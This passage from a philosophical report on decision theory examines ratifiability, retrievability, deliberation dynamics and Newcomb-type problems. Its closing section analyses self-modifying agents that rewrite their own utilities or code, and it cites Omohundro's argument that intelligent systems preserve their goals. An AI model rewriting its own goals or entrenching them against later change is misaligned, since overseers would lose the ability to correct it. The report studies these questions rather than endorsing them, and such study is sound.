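| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | two boxes | two boxes | two boxes |
| Death in Damascus | none | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Nice Demon | A, B | A, B | A, B | none |
| Shell Game | A | A, B, C | A, B, C | none |
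| X, Y and Z | Z | X, Z | Z | Z |
| Dominated A | none | A, B, C | B, C | B, C |

In the X, Y and Z problem, Weirich's rule selects X, which is worth 5 to an agent that chooses it, but only Z, which is worth 4, is retrievable. X is not dominated, but it isn't best on the supposition of any option, so an agent that revises by best steps will not return to it.

In the Nice Demon, each option is a closed group. Neither option is retrievable, although an agent could reasonably choose B and expect 2. The Shell Game also has two closed groups. One is A, the shell worth ten cents, and the other is the pair B and C.

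Adding a poor option can also make good ones irretrievable. In Schwarz's problem with a black box and a white box, both boxes would be retrievable if they were the only options. But the option of opening neither, for a cent, is a closed group by itself, so adding it makes both boxes irretrievable.

A rule that permitted only retrievable options would therefore often permit nothing. Schwarz discusses two responses to a similar difficulty, that some problems have no stable option. We could say that every option in such a problem is irrational, so the agent faces a dilemma, or we could apply the requirement only where some option can meet it. The first response is hard to accept for retrievability, since the Nice Demon is an easy problem in which the agent can get 2. With the second, we would need some other rule for the Nice Demon.

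### Finding the closed groups

An agent, or someone studying it, can find the closed groups as follows:

1. For each option o, calculate EU_o(o') for every option o', and draw an arrow from o to each option that comes out best. If o itself is best, draw an arrow from o to itself.
2. For each option, list every option that the arrows reach from it, including the option itself.
3. Keep an option if it appears on the list of every option that its own list contains. Discard the others.
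4. Put the remaining options with identical lists together. Each set is a closed group.

When there are no ties, every option has exactly one arrow, so closed groups take less work to find. Following the arrows from any option eventually leads back to one already visited, and the options in that loop are a closed group. The next pass starts from an option not yet visited and stops if the arrows lead to one visited in an earlier pass.

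Suppose the arrows lead from A to B, from B to C, from C to B, from D to A, and from E to itself. Starting at A gives A, B, C, B, so B and C form a closed group. Starting at D leads to A, which was already visited. Starting at E gives a second closed group, so nothing is retrievable. If E were removed, B and C would be retrievable.

The agent can use the procedure to work out where its revisions can lead, but not how much it will receive if it ends up there. In Richter's case of a partner who chooses the same way as the agent, both options are retrievable, including the one that will almost certainly cost the agent 1,000.

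### Whether stability gives a reason

Rabinowicz's doubts about stability began with Jeffrey's ratifiability rule. In *Om ratifikationismen*, Rabinowicz (1985) compares that rule with an older one based on the work of the statistician Leonard Savage. The older rule applies when the agent is certain that it cannot influence the states, and requires the agent to maximize expected utility using the probabilities it has just before choosing.

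His example concerns two travellers who want to meet. They have reached different forks in the road and cannot communicate, wait or toss a coin. Each can go left, straight on or right. They meet if both go straight on, or if one goes left and the other goes right. The road straight ahead has a high toll, and the left road is more comfortable than the right. The payoffs for the first traveller are:

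| | Other goes left | Other goes straight | Other goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Go straight | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The travellers are psychologically very alike. In earlier problems of this kind they almost always made the same choice, usually to go left. So the first traveller thinks the other will probably go left. But whatever he decides, he would take his decision as strong evidence that the other has decided the same. Rabinowicz puts the probability of a match above 0.8.

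Suppose that before deciding he thinks the other will go left with probability 0.7, straight on with probability 0.1 and right with probability 0.2. Going right is worth 0.7, going left 0.3 and going straight on −0.4, so by Savage's rule he should go right. But if he decides to go right, he will expect the other to do the same and will wish he had gone left, and if he decides to go left, he will wish he had gone right. Going straight on is the only ratifiable option. If he thinks there is a 0.85 chance that the other will do the same as him, and splits the remainder evenly between the other two options, going straight on is worth 0.35 on the supposition that he chooses it. The corresponding values for left and right are 0.175 and 0.075.

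Weirich's rule also selects going straight, because all three options are unopposed and straight is worth the most on the supposition that the agent chooses it. None of the options is retrievable, because left and right form one closed group and straight forms another.

Rabinowicz defends going right against two objections. One is that if both travellers follow Savage's rule, both go right and fail to meet, whereas they would meet if both went straight. He answers that this cannot be an objection to Savage's rule alone, because the ratifiability rule can also leave everyone worse off than a different rule would. In a prisoner's dilemma, it recommends the dominant option to each person, even though both do worse if both take it than if neither does.

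The other objection is that deciding to go right would give the traveller a justified belief that makes going right look like a mistake. Rabinowicz agrees that the belief would be justified. But before choosing, the traveller thinks that the other will go left and is certain that his own choice cannot change this, so he regards the belief he would acquire as justified but false. Rabinowicz asks why the traveller should base his choice on a belief he now considers false.

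At that time Rabinowicz had no conclusive argument for either rule, and thought stability should have at least some weight. By 1988, in *Ratifiability and stability*, he no longer gave stability any weight.

In the abstract of his 1989 paper, Rabinowicz also charges that following any of the stability requirements is a form of "wishful acting". He does not explain the phrase there, but the machine with two buttons suggests a meaning. Pressing red with the left hand has exactly the same effect as pressing it with the right. An agent that insists on using its left hand, because only then could it be content with pressing red, is choosing an act for the evidence the act would give. It resembles someone who believes something because it would be pleasant if it were true. This is close to the usual complaint against one-boxing, so it is awkward for philosophers who adopted ratifiability to avoid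 one-boxing.

### What a defender of ratifiability can answer

A defender can challenge the claim that the traveller's later belief would be false. The traveller expects the other to go left mainly because he expects to go left himself. With the numbers above, the probability that the other goes left is 0.7 overall, but only 0.075 given that the first traveller decides to go right. So if he did acquire the new belief, it would probably be true, even by the probabilities he has now.

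Rabinowicz could reply that these are the wrong probabilities for evaluating an act. The other traveller is already going left or right, and if he is going left, the first traveller would meet him by going right. The defender can accept this and still ask how probable it is that the other is going left. The first traveller's decision to go right is evidence about that, and it seems wrong to ignore evidence just because it comes from one's own decision.

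Schwarz makes a similar point with the two boxes. If the agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely, opening the white box has an expected payoff of $500,000.50. But choosing the white box would reveal that it almost certainly contains $1 and that the black one contains $1,000. Schwarz holds that a rational agent should take this information into account.

This seems to be the defender's best argument, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Jeffrey's rule. It shows that the agent should use what its choice would reveal, but not that it should reject every option that looks worse than a rival given that information, since choosing the rival would reveal something different. Weirich uses the same information and still permits options that are not ratifiable.

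The argument also depends on when the agent must have its beliefs. Sobel (1990), in *Maximization, Stability of Decision, and Actions in Accordance with Reason*, distinguishes the beliefs and preferences an agent has just before it acts from those it has when it acts. He also distinguishes acts that maximize expected utility from acts whose decisions would be stable. Theorists disagree about both, and an answer to one does not settle the other. Savage's rule maximizes using the earlier beliefs. Harper also uses the earlier beliefs, but only to choose among ratifiable options.

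Weirich assumes instant thought, but he adds in a note that if thought takes time, a decision may have to fit the state of mind that immediately caused it. The traveller's belief that the other is going left would cause his decision to go right. On that view Rabinowicz's question has more force, because the traveller cannot yet have the belief that would count against his decision, though he can foresee that he would have it.

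The condition of indifference is harder for the defender to accommodate. She can say that the two ways of pressing the red button differ, because an agent that presses with its left hand can still justify its act afterwards, while an agent that uses its right hand will know that it should have pressed blue. Skyrms opens his paper on ratifiability with a remark by the ancient sceptic Arcesilaus that a right action is one that "has a probable justification" once someone has performed it. It is reasonable to want this from a decision, but both agents have pressed the same button, so a causal decision theorist still has to explain why the one with the better justification has made the better choice.

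A weaker requirement avoids some of these problems by applying to methods of choice instead of options. *Stable and unstable choices* (Herlitz 2020) argues that it is irrational to accept a method under which an alternative can stop being maximal as soon as someone chooses it. Its examples are theories of distribution that give weight to the status quo, where a choice changes the standard of comparison and not just the evidence.

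If the requirement also covers changes in evidence, it excludes maximizing expected utility by one's current beliefs, because in Death in Damascus either choice stops being best once the man has made it. But it does not exclude Weirich's rule, which already evaluates each option on the supposition that the agent chooses it, and so still recommends staying in Damascus after the man decides to stay. Someone who wants a decision to remain the recommended one after it is made therefore doesn't have to require every option to be ratifiable.

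### Whether a way back gives a reason

Retrievability avoids the charge of wishful acting, at least as reconstructed, because the evidence an option would provide doesn't affect whether that option is retrievable. It also respects dominance and indifference. But maximizing expected utility by one's current beliefs also satisfies all three conditions, and it selects an option in every finite problem. So the conditions count against stability but give no special support to retrievability.

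It is also unclear why being able to return to an option should make it worth choosing, since the agent gains nothing by leaving it and coming back. In Richter's case a retrievable option is disastrous, and in the Nice Demon B is perfectly sensible even though it is irretrievable.

The lack of a way back seems more serious when the agent has a reason to leave. An agent that gives up one-boxing, or the dominated option A, never has a good enough reason to return to it. But in both cases another option pays more in every state, which is already a reason against the choice. X in the X, Y and Z problem is a better test because no option dominates it. An agent that leaves X by best steps ends at Z permanently and gets less than it would have from X. If X is the wrong choice, the reason must be that Y would have paid 6 when the agent chose X, which already counts against X under Jeffrey's test.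 If that incentive is not decisive, it is hard to see how the agent's failure to return from Z could make it decisive.

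## When the agent changes its mind by degrees

Weirich and Rabinowicz both treat revision as a series of complete switches from one choice to another, but second thoughts often develop gradually. A man who starts to doubt his plan to stay in Damascus becomes a little less sure that he will stay, and so a little less sure that Death is waiting there. Skyrms began to model this kind of deliberation in the early 1980s and developed the theory in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). An agent that revises its choice gradually can settle between two options, and this changes which decisions it can return to.

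### The update rule

The agent in Skyrms's model gives each of its own options a probability. These probabilities make up its state of indecision. The value of that state, called the status quo, is the average of the options' current expected utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

SQ = Σ p(o) · EU(o)

The agent compares each option with the status quo and moves probability towards the better ones. The online simulator *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo, 2008) uses a version called Nash dynamics. An option's covetability is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or zero if it does not:

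Cov(o) = max(EU(o) − SQ, 0)

The new probability of each option is then

p′(o) = (k · p(o) + Cov(o)) / (k + Σ Cov(o'))

where the sum runs over all the options. The positive number k measures the agent's caution. The higher it is, the more slowly the agent moves towards options that look better.

After each step, the agent's new probabilities for its own options are evidence about the prediction, so it recalculates the expected utilities and applies the rule again. It stops when no option is better than the status quo. Because the status quo is an average, every option that still has some probability must then be exactly as good as the status quo. A dominated option can't meet this condition, since the option that dominates it would be better than the status quo. So gradual deliberation never stops with any probability on a dominated option, and in this respect it agrees with retrievability.

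Nash dynamics is only one possible rule. *Dynamic Deliberation* (Harper 1993) describes Skyrms's class of rules that "seek the good". These rules raise an option's probability only if the option is better than the status quo, and they raise the total probability of the better options. They all have the same resting points. Skyrms also studied a "Darwin" rule, which multiplies an option's probability by the ratio of its expected utility to that of the status quo. An option with probability zero stays at zero, so an agent already certain of A would never switch to B, however good B looked.

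### Death in Damascus, one step at a time

Take the earlier payoffs for Death in Damascus and a perfect predictor. An agent that gives probability 0.9 to A, staying in Damascus, also gives probability 0.9 to Death's expecting A. Staying is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, and B, going to Aleppo, is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1. The status quo is 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 8.1 = 2.52. So B has a covetability of 5.58 and A has none. With k = 10, the new probability of A is

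p′(A) = (10 × 0.9 + 0) / (10 + 5.58) ≈ 0.58

B is still slightly better, by 5.2 to 4.8, so the probability of A falls a little further. It settles at 5/9, or about 0.556, where, as Weirich noted, the two options look equally good. Under the path criteria, the agent switches from A to B, back to A, and so on. The cautious agent instead moves gradually to this intermediate probability and stays there.

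The probability of A after each step depends heavily on k:

| Step | k = 10 | k = 3 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.578 | 0.315 | 0.137 |
| 2 | 0.565 | 0.656 | 0.885 |
| 3 | 0.559 | 0.470 | 0.142 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.583 | 0.884 |

With k = 3 the agent overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last. With k = 1 its probability for A keeps swinging between about 0.14 and 0.88. Near the resting point, the swings shrink if k is above about 2.2 and grow if it is below. As k approaches zero, the swings get closer to the complete switches of the path criteria. With k = 0.01, for instance, the probability alternates between about 0.999 and 0.001.

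Strictly speaking, the agent never returns to certainty about A at any positive k. A step in favour of A shrinks the probability of B but does not remove it. A hasty agent gets almost all the way back, over and over. A cautious agent that starts out certain of A leaves and does not come near it again. (With k = 10 it happens to land on 5/9 in a single step.)

Harper writes that a rule that seeks the good will lead to a resting point if beliefs respond continuously to the agent's changing probabilities. This can only mean that a resting point exists, since the agent in the k = 1 column never reaches it. Skyrms acknowledges that a short-sighted deliberator may not reach a decision in such cases. He adds that one who foresees the problem may as well ignore ratifiability and take whatever currently looks best, as Rabinowicz also advises.

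The choice of k can also determine where the agent ends up. In the earlier problem with options X, Y and Z, an agent that switches completely to the best option goes from X to Y, then to Z, where it stays. An agent with k = 10 that starts out certain of X also moves towards Y, but Y's advantage shrinks as the agent does so. When X and Y each have probability 1/2, both are worth 3.5 and Z is worth only 1.5, so the agent settles there without ever moving towards Z. With k = 0.1, the agent jumps to a probability of 0.91 for Y, sees that Z is now better, and ends up at Z. Rabinowicz's criterion counts only Z as retrievable in this problem, but an agent that starts at X reaches Z only if it takes large steps.

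It is not clear what would make one value of k more rational than another. Skyrms has the agent deliberate in stages because each stage can produce new information, which the agent should use if thinking takes little enough effort. Harper objects that the Darwin rule keeps an agent moving slowly even when there is nothing left to learn. In one of his games the other player's choice is fixed after one stage, yet the first player moves slowly towards the obvious reply for eight more stages and still isn't certain of it. He thinks a rational agent would take a shortcut. In Death in Damascus each shift does bring new information, which gives the agent a reason to be cautious and not jump all the way to B, but doesn't determine how cautious it should be.

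### Is indecision a decision?

An agent at the resting point still has to go somewhere. Decision theorists disagree about what the probabilities 5/9 and 4/9 then amount to.

In Skyrms's model, the probabilities an agent gives its options describe an agent that has not made up its mind. Harper suggests reading them as a default mixed act, the best estimate of what the agent would do if it were forced to choose at that moment. Pacuit's *Models of Strategic Reasoning* uses the same term and assumes that decision makers always make a decision. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce give the resting point a larger role, holding that a causal decision theorist should finish deliberating there. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes Joyce's version, in which the agent ends up with probabilities that make it indifferent between all the options it gives any probability. If the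 agent has a chance device, it can carry out the mixture. But both pure options are as good as the mixture at that point, so Joyce regards them all as permissible, according to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023).

The man may therefore stay in Damascus, but he would be picking one of two options that look equally good, not returning to his decision to stay. If he became confident of his pick and kept deliberating, the other city would look better again.

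Skyrms reaches the same kind of resting point without any dynamics. In his Mean Demon problem, which has the structure of Death in Damascus, the agent loses 50 if it takes the first act and the demon has predicted it, 100 if it takes the second act and the demon has predicted it, and nothing otherwise. If the agent knows in advance that it will maximize expected utility and will learn nothing relevant before it acts, its only consistent probabilities are 2/3 for the first act and 1/3 for the second. At any other probabilities, one act would have higher expected utility, so the agent would know that it was going to take that act, which would contradict those probabilities. At 2/3 both acts maximize expected utility, so the agent can't infer which one it will take. The resting point is therefore coherent, but it doesn't help the agent choose.

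Suppose that remaining undecided does count as an option, as Schwarz suggested for his boxes. Call this option M, and suppose that an agent who chooses it believes Death is in Damascus with probability 5/9. On the supposition of M, all three options are worth 5, so M is ratifiable. But M is not retrievable. An agent settled on A values B at 9 and M at about 4.6, and an agent settled on B values A at 10 and M at about 5.6. The best step from either city is therefore to the other city, not to M. By Rabinowicz's criterion, the agent can return to either city but not to indecision, whereas a sufficiently cautious deliberator returns only to indecision.

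### When the choice stops being evidence

So far the agent's choice has been evidence about the prediction throughout deliberation. Eells argued that self-knowledge removes this evidence, and Simon Huttegger turned the idea into a model with two processes. Khan applies that model to Death in Damascus.

In the first process, the agent becomes more likely to flee when fleeing has the higher expected utility by the evidential rule, and less likely when staying does. In the second, two conditional probabilities move towards each other: the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent flees, and the probability that he is there if the agent stays. Once they are equal, the agent's choice is no longer evidence about where Death is. Khan considers cases in which the agent knows itself well enough for this to happen.

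In Khan's version, survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and fleeing subtracts 1. If x is the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the agent stays, and y is the probability given that it flees, then staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9 − 10y. The options are equally good when x + y = 0.9, and Khan calls these points the plane of indifference. If x and y approach each other at equal speed, their sum never changes, so the agent never crosses the plane. An agent that starts out treating Death as 99 percent reliable has x = 0.01 and y = 0.99, which add up to 1. The two probabilities meet at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing is worth 4. This agent becomes certain that it will stay, even if it began by expecting to flee.

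So an agent can gradually return to a firm decision for A, but only because the evidence that made A unstable disappears along the way. The result also depends on the starting values of x and y. If they add up to less than 0.9, the agent ends up certain that it will flee.

Newcomb's problem is less sensitive to where the agent starts. With the usual amounts, the evidential rule favors one-boxing only while the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. As the two probabilities converge, the gap eventually falls below 0.001, and the agent takes both boxes wherever it began.

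Khan mainly asks whether this evidential deliberation could end at Joyce's resting point, which the paper gives as a 0.474 probability of fleeing. It could, but only if the agent started there or the two processes ran at precisely matched speeds, which Khan reasonably considers forced. According to a footnote, 0.474 comes from applying Joyce's treatment of the Murder Lesion case to a Death who is 99 percent reliable, and updating until the two options are equally good. With the stated payoffs, the options are equally good when the agent believes there is a 0.45 probability that Death is in Aleppo. If Death is 99 percent reliable, that happens when the agent's probability of fleeing is about 0.449, not 0.474. The figure 0.474 is 9/19, which would be correct for a perfect predictor if fleeing and dying were worth 0 instead of −1, so this may be how it arose. The discrepancy does not affect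 Khan's argument, because reaching 0.449 would take just as much fine-tuning.

### What the settled agent expects

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent at the resting point still reasons badly, even though it has stopped changing its mind. They defend functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were selecting the output of its decision procedure, including in any predictor's model of that procedure. In their version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. An agent that follows functional decision theory accepts that Death will be wherever it goes, so it stays and saves the $1,000. Weirich's rule also recommends staying.

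Their causal decision theorist, Carl, has four ways to stop changing his mind. He can deceive himself about where he is going, deliberate until Death arrives, give up after some number of rounds, or settle at a resting point, as Arntzenius and Joyce suggest. Here the resting point is a 50.05 percent probability of staying and a 49.95 percent probability of fleeing. Carl may use a pseudorandom source to choose between the cities, but Death can predict that too.

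Suppose someone offers Carl a truly random coin for a dollar. If he flips it to choose his city, he has an even chance of surviving. He knows that without it he is certain to die. But when he evaluates his options, he treats Death's location as independent of his own, so he already gives himself roughly an even chance without the coin and turns it down. With the payoffs in the earlier table, the settled agent values either city at 5, though it believes it will get 1 with probability 5/9 and 0 otherwise, an average of about 0.56.

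Carl's predictions conflict with the hypothetical situations he uses to compare his options, but his beliefs don't contradict each other. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that he never believes he can escape. A causal decision theorist can therefore reply that expected utility compares what each act would bring about given where Death already is, and was never meant to be a forecast. On this view, if Death is in Aleppo, the man would survive by staying in Damascus. Gibbard and Harper took this position when they accepted that whichever city he chooses, he would have done better to choose the other.

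This answers the charge of inconsistency, but refusing the coin still seems wrong. Carl gives up an even chance of survival to save a dollar, and the only reason to do so is a calculation whose result he does not expect to come true. The objection does not apply to every theory that gives priority to causes, since Weirich's rule would favour buying the coin.

### Newcomb insurance

Settling between options is harder to accept when it affects a second choice. Arif Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem has two stages. First the agent takes one box or two. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. Before opening anything, the agent must bet on the prediction. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs in dollars are:

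| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet right | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Two boxes, bet right | 25 | 25 |
| Two boxes, bet wrong | 175 | −25 |

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) considers a predictor that is right 80 percent of the time. Whichever prediction was made, a strategy that bets the prediction is right yields $50 less than taking the other number of boxes and betting it is wrong. The two remaining strategies, which both bet "wrong", are unstable because an agent set on either one expects more from the other. An agent set on one box expects $75, but would expect $135 from switching to two. An agent set on two boxes expects only $15, but would expect $75 from switching to one.

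These two strategies form the only closed group, so only they are retrievable. All four strategies pass Weirich's test, because a path of weak improvement leads back to each. His second stage then selects one box and "right", which is worth 85 to an agent that chooses it. This strategy is dominated, so Ahmed's problem, which he devised for another purpose, supports Rabinowicz's complaint.

Ahmed wanted to show that causal decision theorists can also end up with a dominated strategy. Once the agent has taken its boxes, it thinks the prediction was right with probability 0.8, so it expects to gain $5 by betting on "right" and lose $5 by betting on "wrong". An agent that foresees this chooses only between the two strategies that end in "right", although both are dominated. Its choice is then stable, but it depends on its initial opinion. It takes one box if it first thought the predictor probably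 expected one-boxing, and two boxes if it first thought the opposite.

### Stable access

One response to unstable problems is to stop asking agents to maximize a quantity that shifts as they choose. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells reject decision rules that rely on quantities to which the agent lacks *stable access*. By their definition, which Neal quotes, an agent has stable access to a quantity if and only if there is some option that the agent can know to maximize the quantity, and could still know to maximize it on the supposition that the agent chooses that option. Neal points out that causal expected utility fails this condition in the insurance problem when the agent chooses among whole strategies.

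Stable access concerns a quantity, while retrievability concerns an option, but one can compare what they require. For an agent that knows its own beliefs, stable access to causal expected utility requires an option that is best now and would still be best if the agent chose it. Such an option must be ratifiable. It need not be retrievable:

- In Death in Damascus both options are retrievable, but the agent has no stable access, because neither is ratifiable.
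- In the Nice Demon neither option is retrievable, but an agent that is 0.9 confident of A has stable access, because A is best now and remains best if chosen.
- In the Shell Game a ratifiable option exists, but most agents lack stable access. The ten-cent shell is best only for an agent that is already almost certain the predictor expected it.

Stable access is therefore more like Jeffrey's test than like either of the path criteria. It depends on whether the agent would have a reason to leave, regardless of whether there is a way back.

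### A button and a hidden timer

Neal also describes how an unstable agent might come to act. A display shows "1" or "2", the number of boxes the agent will take, and a button changes it. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, but the agent can't tell exactly when time will run out. The number displayed when time runs out is final.

Suppose the agent plans to bet on "wrong". While the display shows "1", the agent grows more confident that it will take one box and that the predictor expected this, until taking two boxes looks better and it presses the button. Then the reverse happens. Its probability of ending up with one box and the fraction of time the display shows "1" both stay close to 1/2. If the transparent box holds $40 instead of being empty, that fraction falls to 1/6.

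This agent keeps returning to each tentative choice while its beliefs stay near a resting point. The same agent can therefore switch completely between tentative choices while gradually revising its expectations about where those choices will end. It can return to "1" any number of times without ever regaining its confidence that it will take one box.

Neal doubts that an ordinary predictor could be 80 percent accurate about such an agent. The final choice depends on the exact timing of the last button presses, which a distracting thought or an uncomfortable chair could alter. If the choice is independent of the prediction, and the agent thinks each prediction equally likely, the agent should expect the predictor to be right only half the time, so the bet on "right" would be a bad one.

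Neal concludes that the problem is possible only if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts in detail. An agent that could not tell whether it was the original or the simulation would have to accept that its choice might cause the prediction. Taking one box and betting on "right" would then be ratifiable, with an expected payoff close to $125. Neal argues that causal and evidential decision theory would both recommend this choice. But he questions whether such a simulation could be nearly perfect, because in an agent this unstable even a tiny inaccuracy might grow until it changed the final choice.

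## When the agent rewrites itself

A man who gives up Damascus for Aleppo still wants the same things and compares the cities in the same way, so he can reconsider Damascus on the terms he used before. This may not be true of an agent that modifies itself, such as a computer program that can edit its own code. In self-modification, an agent changes its own policy, utilities or decision rule. The modified agent would then have to decide whether to go back, and it may no longer want what the earlier one wanted.

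### What deliberation leaves in place

Ordinary deliberation meets three conditions:

- The standard of evaluation stays fixed. The agent uses the same utilities and the same decision rule throughout. Its beliefs about the prediction change with its choice, but the conditional probabilities P(s | o) behind those changes do not.
- Every option stays available. Leaning towards Aleppo doesn't stop the man from choosing Damascus later.
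- Going back to an option restores the agent's earlier state. If the man settles on Damascus again, he has the beliefs he had the first time, and the same reason to leave.

Khan's model of Death in Damascus already breaks the first condition, because those conditional probabilities change as the agent deliberates.

Self-modification can break all three. An agent can give itself new utilities or delete the code it needs to make further changes. It can also restore an old policy too late, after someone has read the revised code and acted on it.

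### Versions in place of options

In the earlier diagrams, each node represented an option. For an agent that rewrites itself, each node has to represent a version of the agent, with three parts: its policy, its standard of evaluation, and the information it has saved, such as memories and copies of earlier code. The policy alone is not enough, because two agents with the same policy may want different things and so make different changes next.

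Weirich's 1986 formula already allows for choices that alter the agent's desires, but he and Rabinowicz defined their criteria for options within a single decision. This report extends those criteria to versions, and the extension should not be attributed to either of them.

Write V_n(m) for the value that version n, by its own standard, puts on turning itself into version m. V_n(n) is then the value of staying as it is. The two criteria become:

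- Version m opposes version n if n can turn itself into m, V_n(m) > V_n(n), and no path of weak improvement leads from m back to n. Each step on such a path must be one that the version taking it can carry out and considers no worse than staying as it is. A version passes Weirich's test if no other version opposes it.
- Version n is retrievable if best steps lead to it from every other version. A best step goes to the version that comes out best by the current version's standard, among those the current version can turn itself into.

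Weirich's proof that some option always passes depends only on which arrows connect the options, so it also works for versions with different standards. The same is true of the result that retrievable options exist exactly when there is a single closed group. Both results need a finite number of versions, which is a restriction because an agent that logs every rewrite never becomes exactly what it was before. We can avoid this problem by counting two versions as the same if the difference in their saved information affects neither what they do nor what they prefer.

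However, retrievability loses the advantage of always excluding dominated options, because the proof that it does so assumed the same payoffs on every supposition. An agent that comes to value leaving the transparent box closed at more than $1,000 will go back to one-boxing, even though two-boxing pays more money in every state.

### Losing the way back to Damascus

Suppose that switching to Aleppo (B) also rewrites the man's utilities, so that he values going there at 11 if Death expects him there. The other payoffs stay the same, and Death is a perfect predictor.

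| Version of the man | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Set on Damascus, original utilities | 1 | 9 |
| Set on Aleppo, original utilities | 10 | 0 |
| Set on Aleppo, rewritten utilities | 10 | 11 |

The man starts in the top row and switches to Aleppo, because 9 is more than 1. With his original utilities he would then turn back, but with the new ones he prefers Aleppo by 11 to 10 and keeps going, so B opposes A. In the original problem Weirich's rule selected staying, but now it selects going to Aleppo, which is also the only retrievable choice. Any new value above 10 has this effect. At exactly 10 the cities would tie, and a tie is enough for a path back.

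The man has done worse by his original utilities, since he gets 0 in Aleppo and would have got 1 in Damascus, so it is hard to see the missing path as an objection to staying. Weirich excused the decision to stay because acting on the incentive to leave achieves nothing by the agent's own aim. Leaving still achieves nothing by the man's original aim. It achieves something only by his new aim, which he acquired by leaving. The futility argument needs a single standard for the whole journey, so Weirich's test loses much of its support when the standard changes on the way.

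Foreseeing the change would not help the man. While he intends to go to Damascus, he believes that Death is there and that he would be safe in Aleppo. He can also foresee that, with his present utilities, he would turn back. A rewrite that keeps him on the road to Aleppo therefore looks useful to him, judged by those utilities.

### Finding a way back to one box

Self-modification can also open a path. In Newcomb's problem, no amount of deliberation brings a causal decision theorist back to one-boxing. But suppose the agent can rewrite itself before the predictor examines it, and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about the policy it finds. Causal reasoning then gives these values:

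| | One-boxing policy | Two-boxing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| After it, for an agent set on one box | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| After it, for an agent set on two boxes | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Before the prediction is made, the agent's policy is one of the causes of what goes into the opaque box. An agent that has reasoned its way to two-boxing therefore has a reason to rewrite itself as a one-boxer, and it can see this without changing its utilities or its causal decision rule. After the prediction is made, the same rule gives a one-boxer a reason to rewrite itself as a two-boxer.

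The agent gains nothing if it changes only its policy. If it keeps its causal standard and can still edit itself after the prediction, it will switch back to two-boxing. A good predictor will foresee this and leave the opaque box empty. To get the million, the agent must also change its standard or give up the ability to edit itself later, so that it won't switch back. It may therefore return to its old policy of one-boxing, but it will differ from the version that first held that policy.

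Two-boxers can accept all this, since here the rewrite causes the million to be in the box. The agent can return to its earlier decision because it can now influence the prediction, so this case doesn't support one-boxing in the original problem, where it has no such influence.

### What a causal decision theorist would become

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a more general account of such rewrites. Its main example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of it. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that thinks its copy will cooperate with probability p, whatever the agent itself does, values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1. So a causal decision theorist and its copy both defect, and each gets 1.

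The agent may rewrite itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, each copy may rewrite itself at time 3, and the copies play each other at time 4. At time 1, causal reasoning favours becoming a cooperator. The copy will be the same as whatever the agent turns itself into, so the change raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2. An agent that did not become a cooperator at time 1 has no reason to do so at time 3, because it regards the other copy's choice as independent of its own.

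The agent's preferences are the same at both times, but it works out the effects of its acts from a different point in time. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that, under causal decision theory, an agent at any time t should permanently adopt the rule of always doing what would have been best according to causal reasoning as of time t. They grant that if someone could reprogram one of the agents after the copying, causal reasoning would rightly lead it to defect.

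The successor would not change back, although this and what follows are inferences from their account. At time 3, the successor still reasons as of time 1, when a disposition to change back would have passed to both copies and led both to defect. Changing back is therefore worth 1, and staying as it is is worth 2. An agent that did not rewrite itself at time 1 also stays as it is. After the copying, each version is a closed group and neither is retrievable, as in the Nice Demon. Before the copying, there is only one closed group, which contains the successor. At that stage, the original version fails Weirich's test because the successor looks better and no path leads back to the original.

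If the agent had changed only its policy at time 1 and kept its causal standard, each copy would change back at time 3, because 2p + 1 is more than 2p. The Newcomb agent had the same problem after the prediction.

There are also policies that the successor can never reach. In the Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has a copy of the agent's original code and could release a virus that would cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each. The agent can stop the virus by paying $100 million, and the researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides. If the agent were the kind that would use this chance to rule out paying, the researcher could work that out from the original code and would not release the virus.

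A causal agent wouldn't make this rewrite. The researcher's prediction depends on the original code, which the agent can no longer affect, so the agent sees only that refusing would cost $50 million more than paying if the virus came. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Its successor has the same weakness, because it too reasons from a time after the original code existed. They conclude that self-modifying causal agents would not arrive at a satisfactory way of making decisions. A committed causal decision theorist may reject that conclusion but still accept that such an agent rewrites itself only to gain benefits it can still cause, so it can't reach a policy whose benefits depend on its having had that policy earlier.

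### How an agent values its future selves

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions share it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that this depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In their model each action has two parts, something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent:

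| Agent | Judges future events by | Expects its future acts to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utilities it will have then | Its current or future policy | Seeks it |
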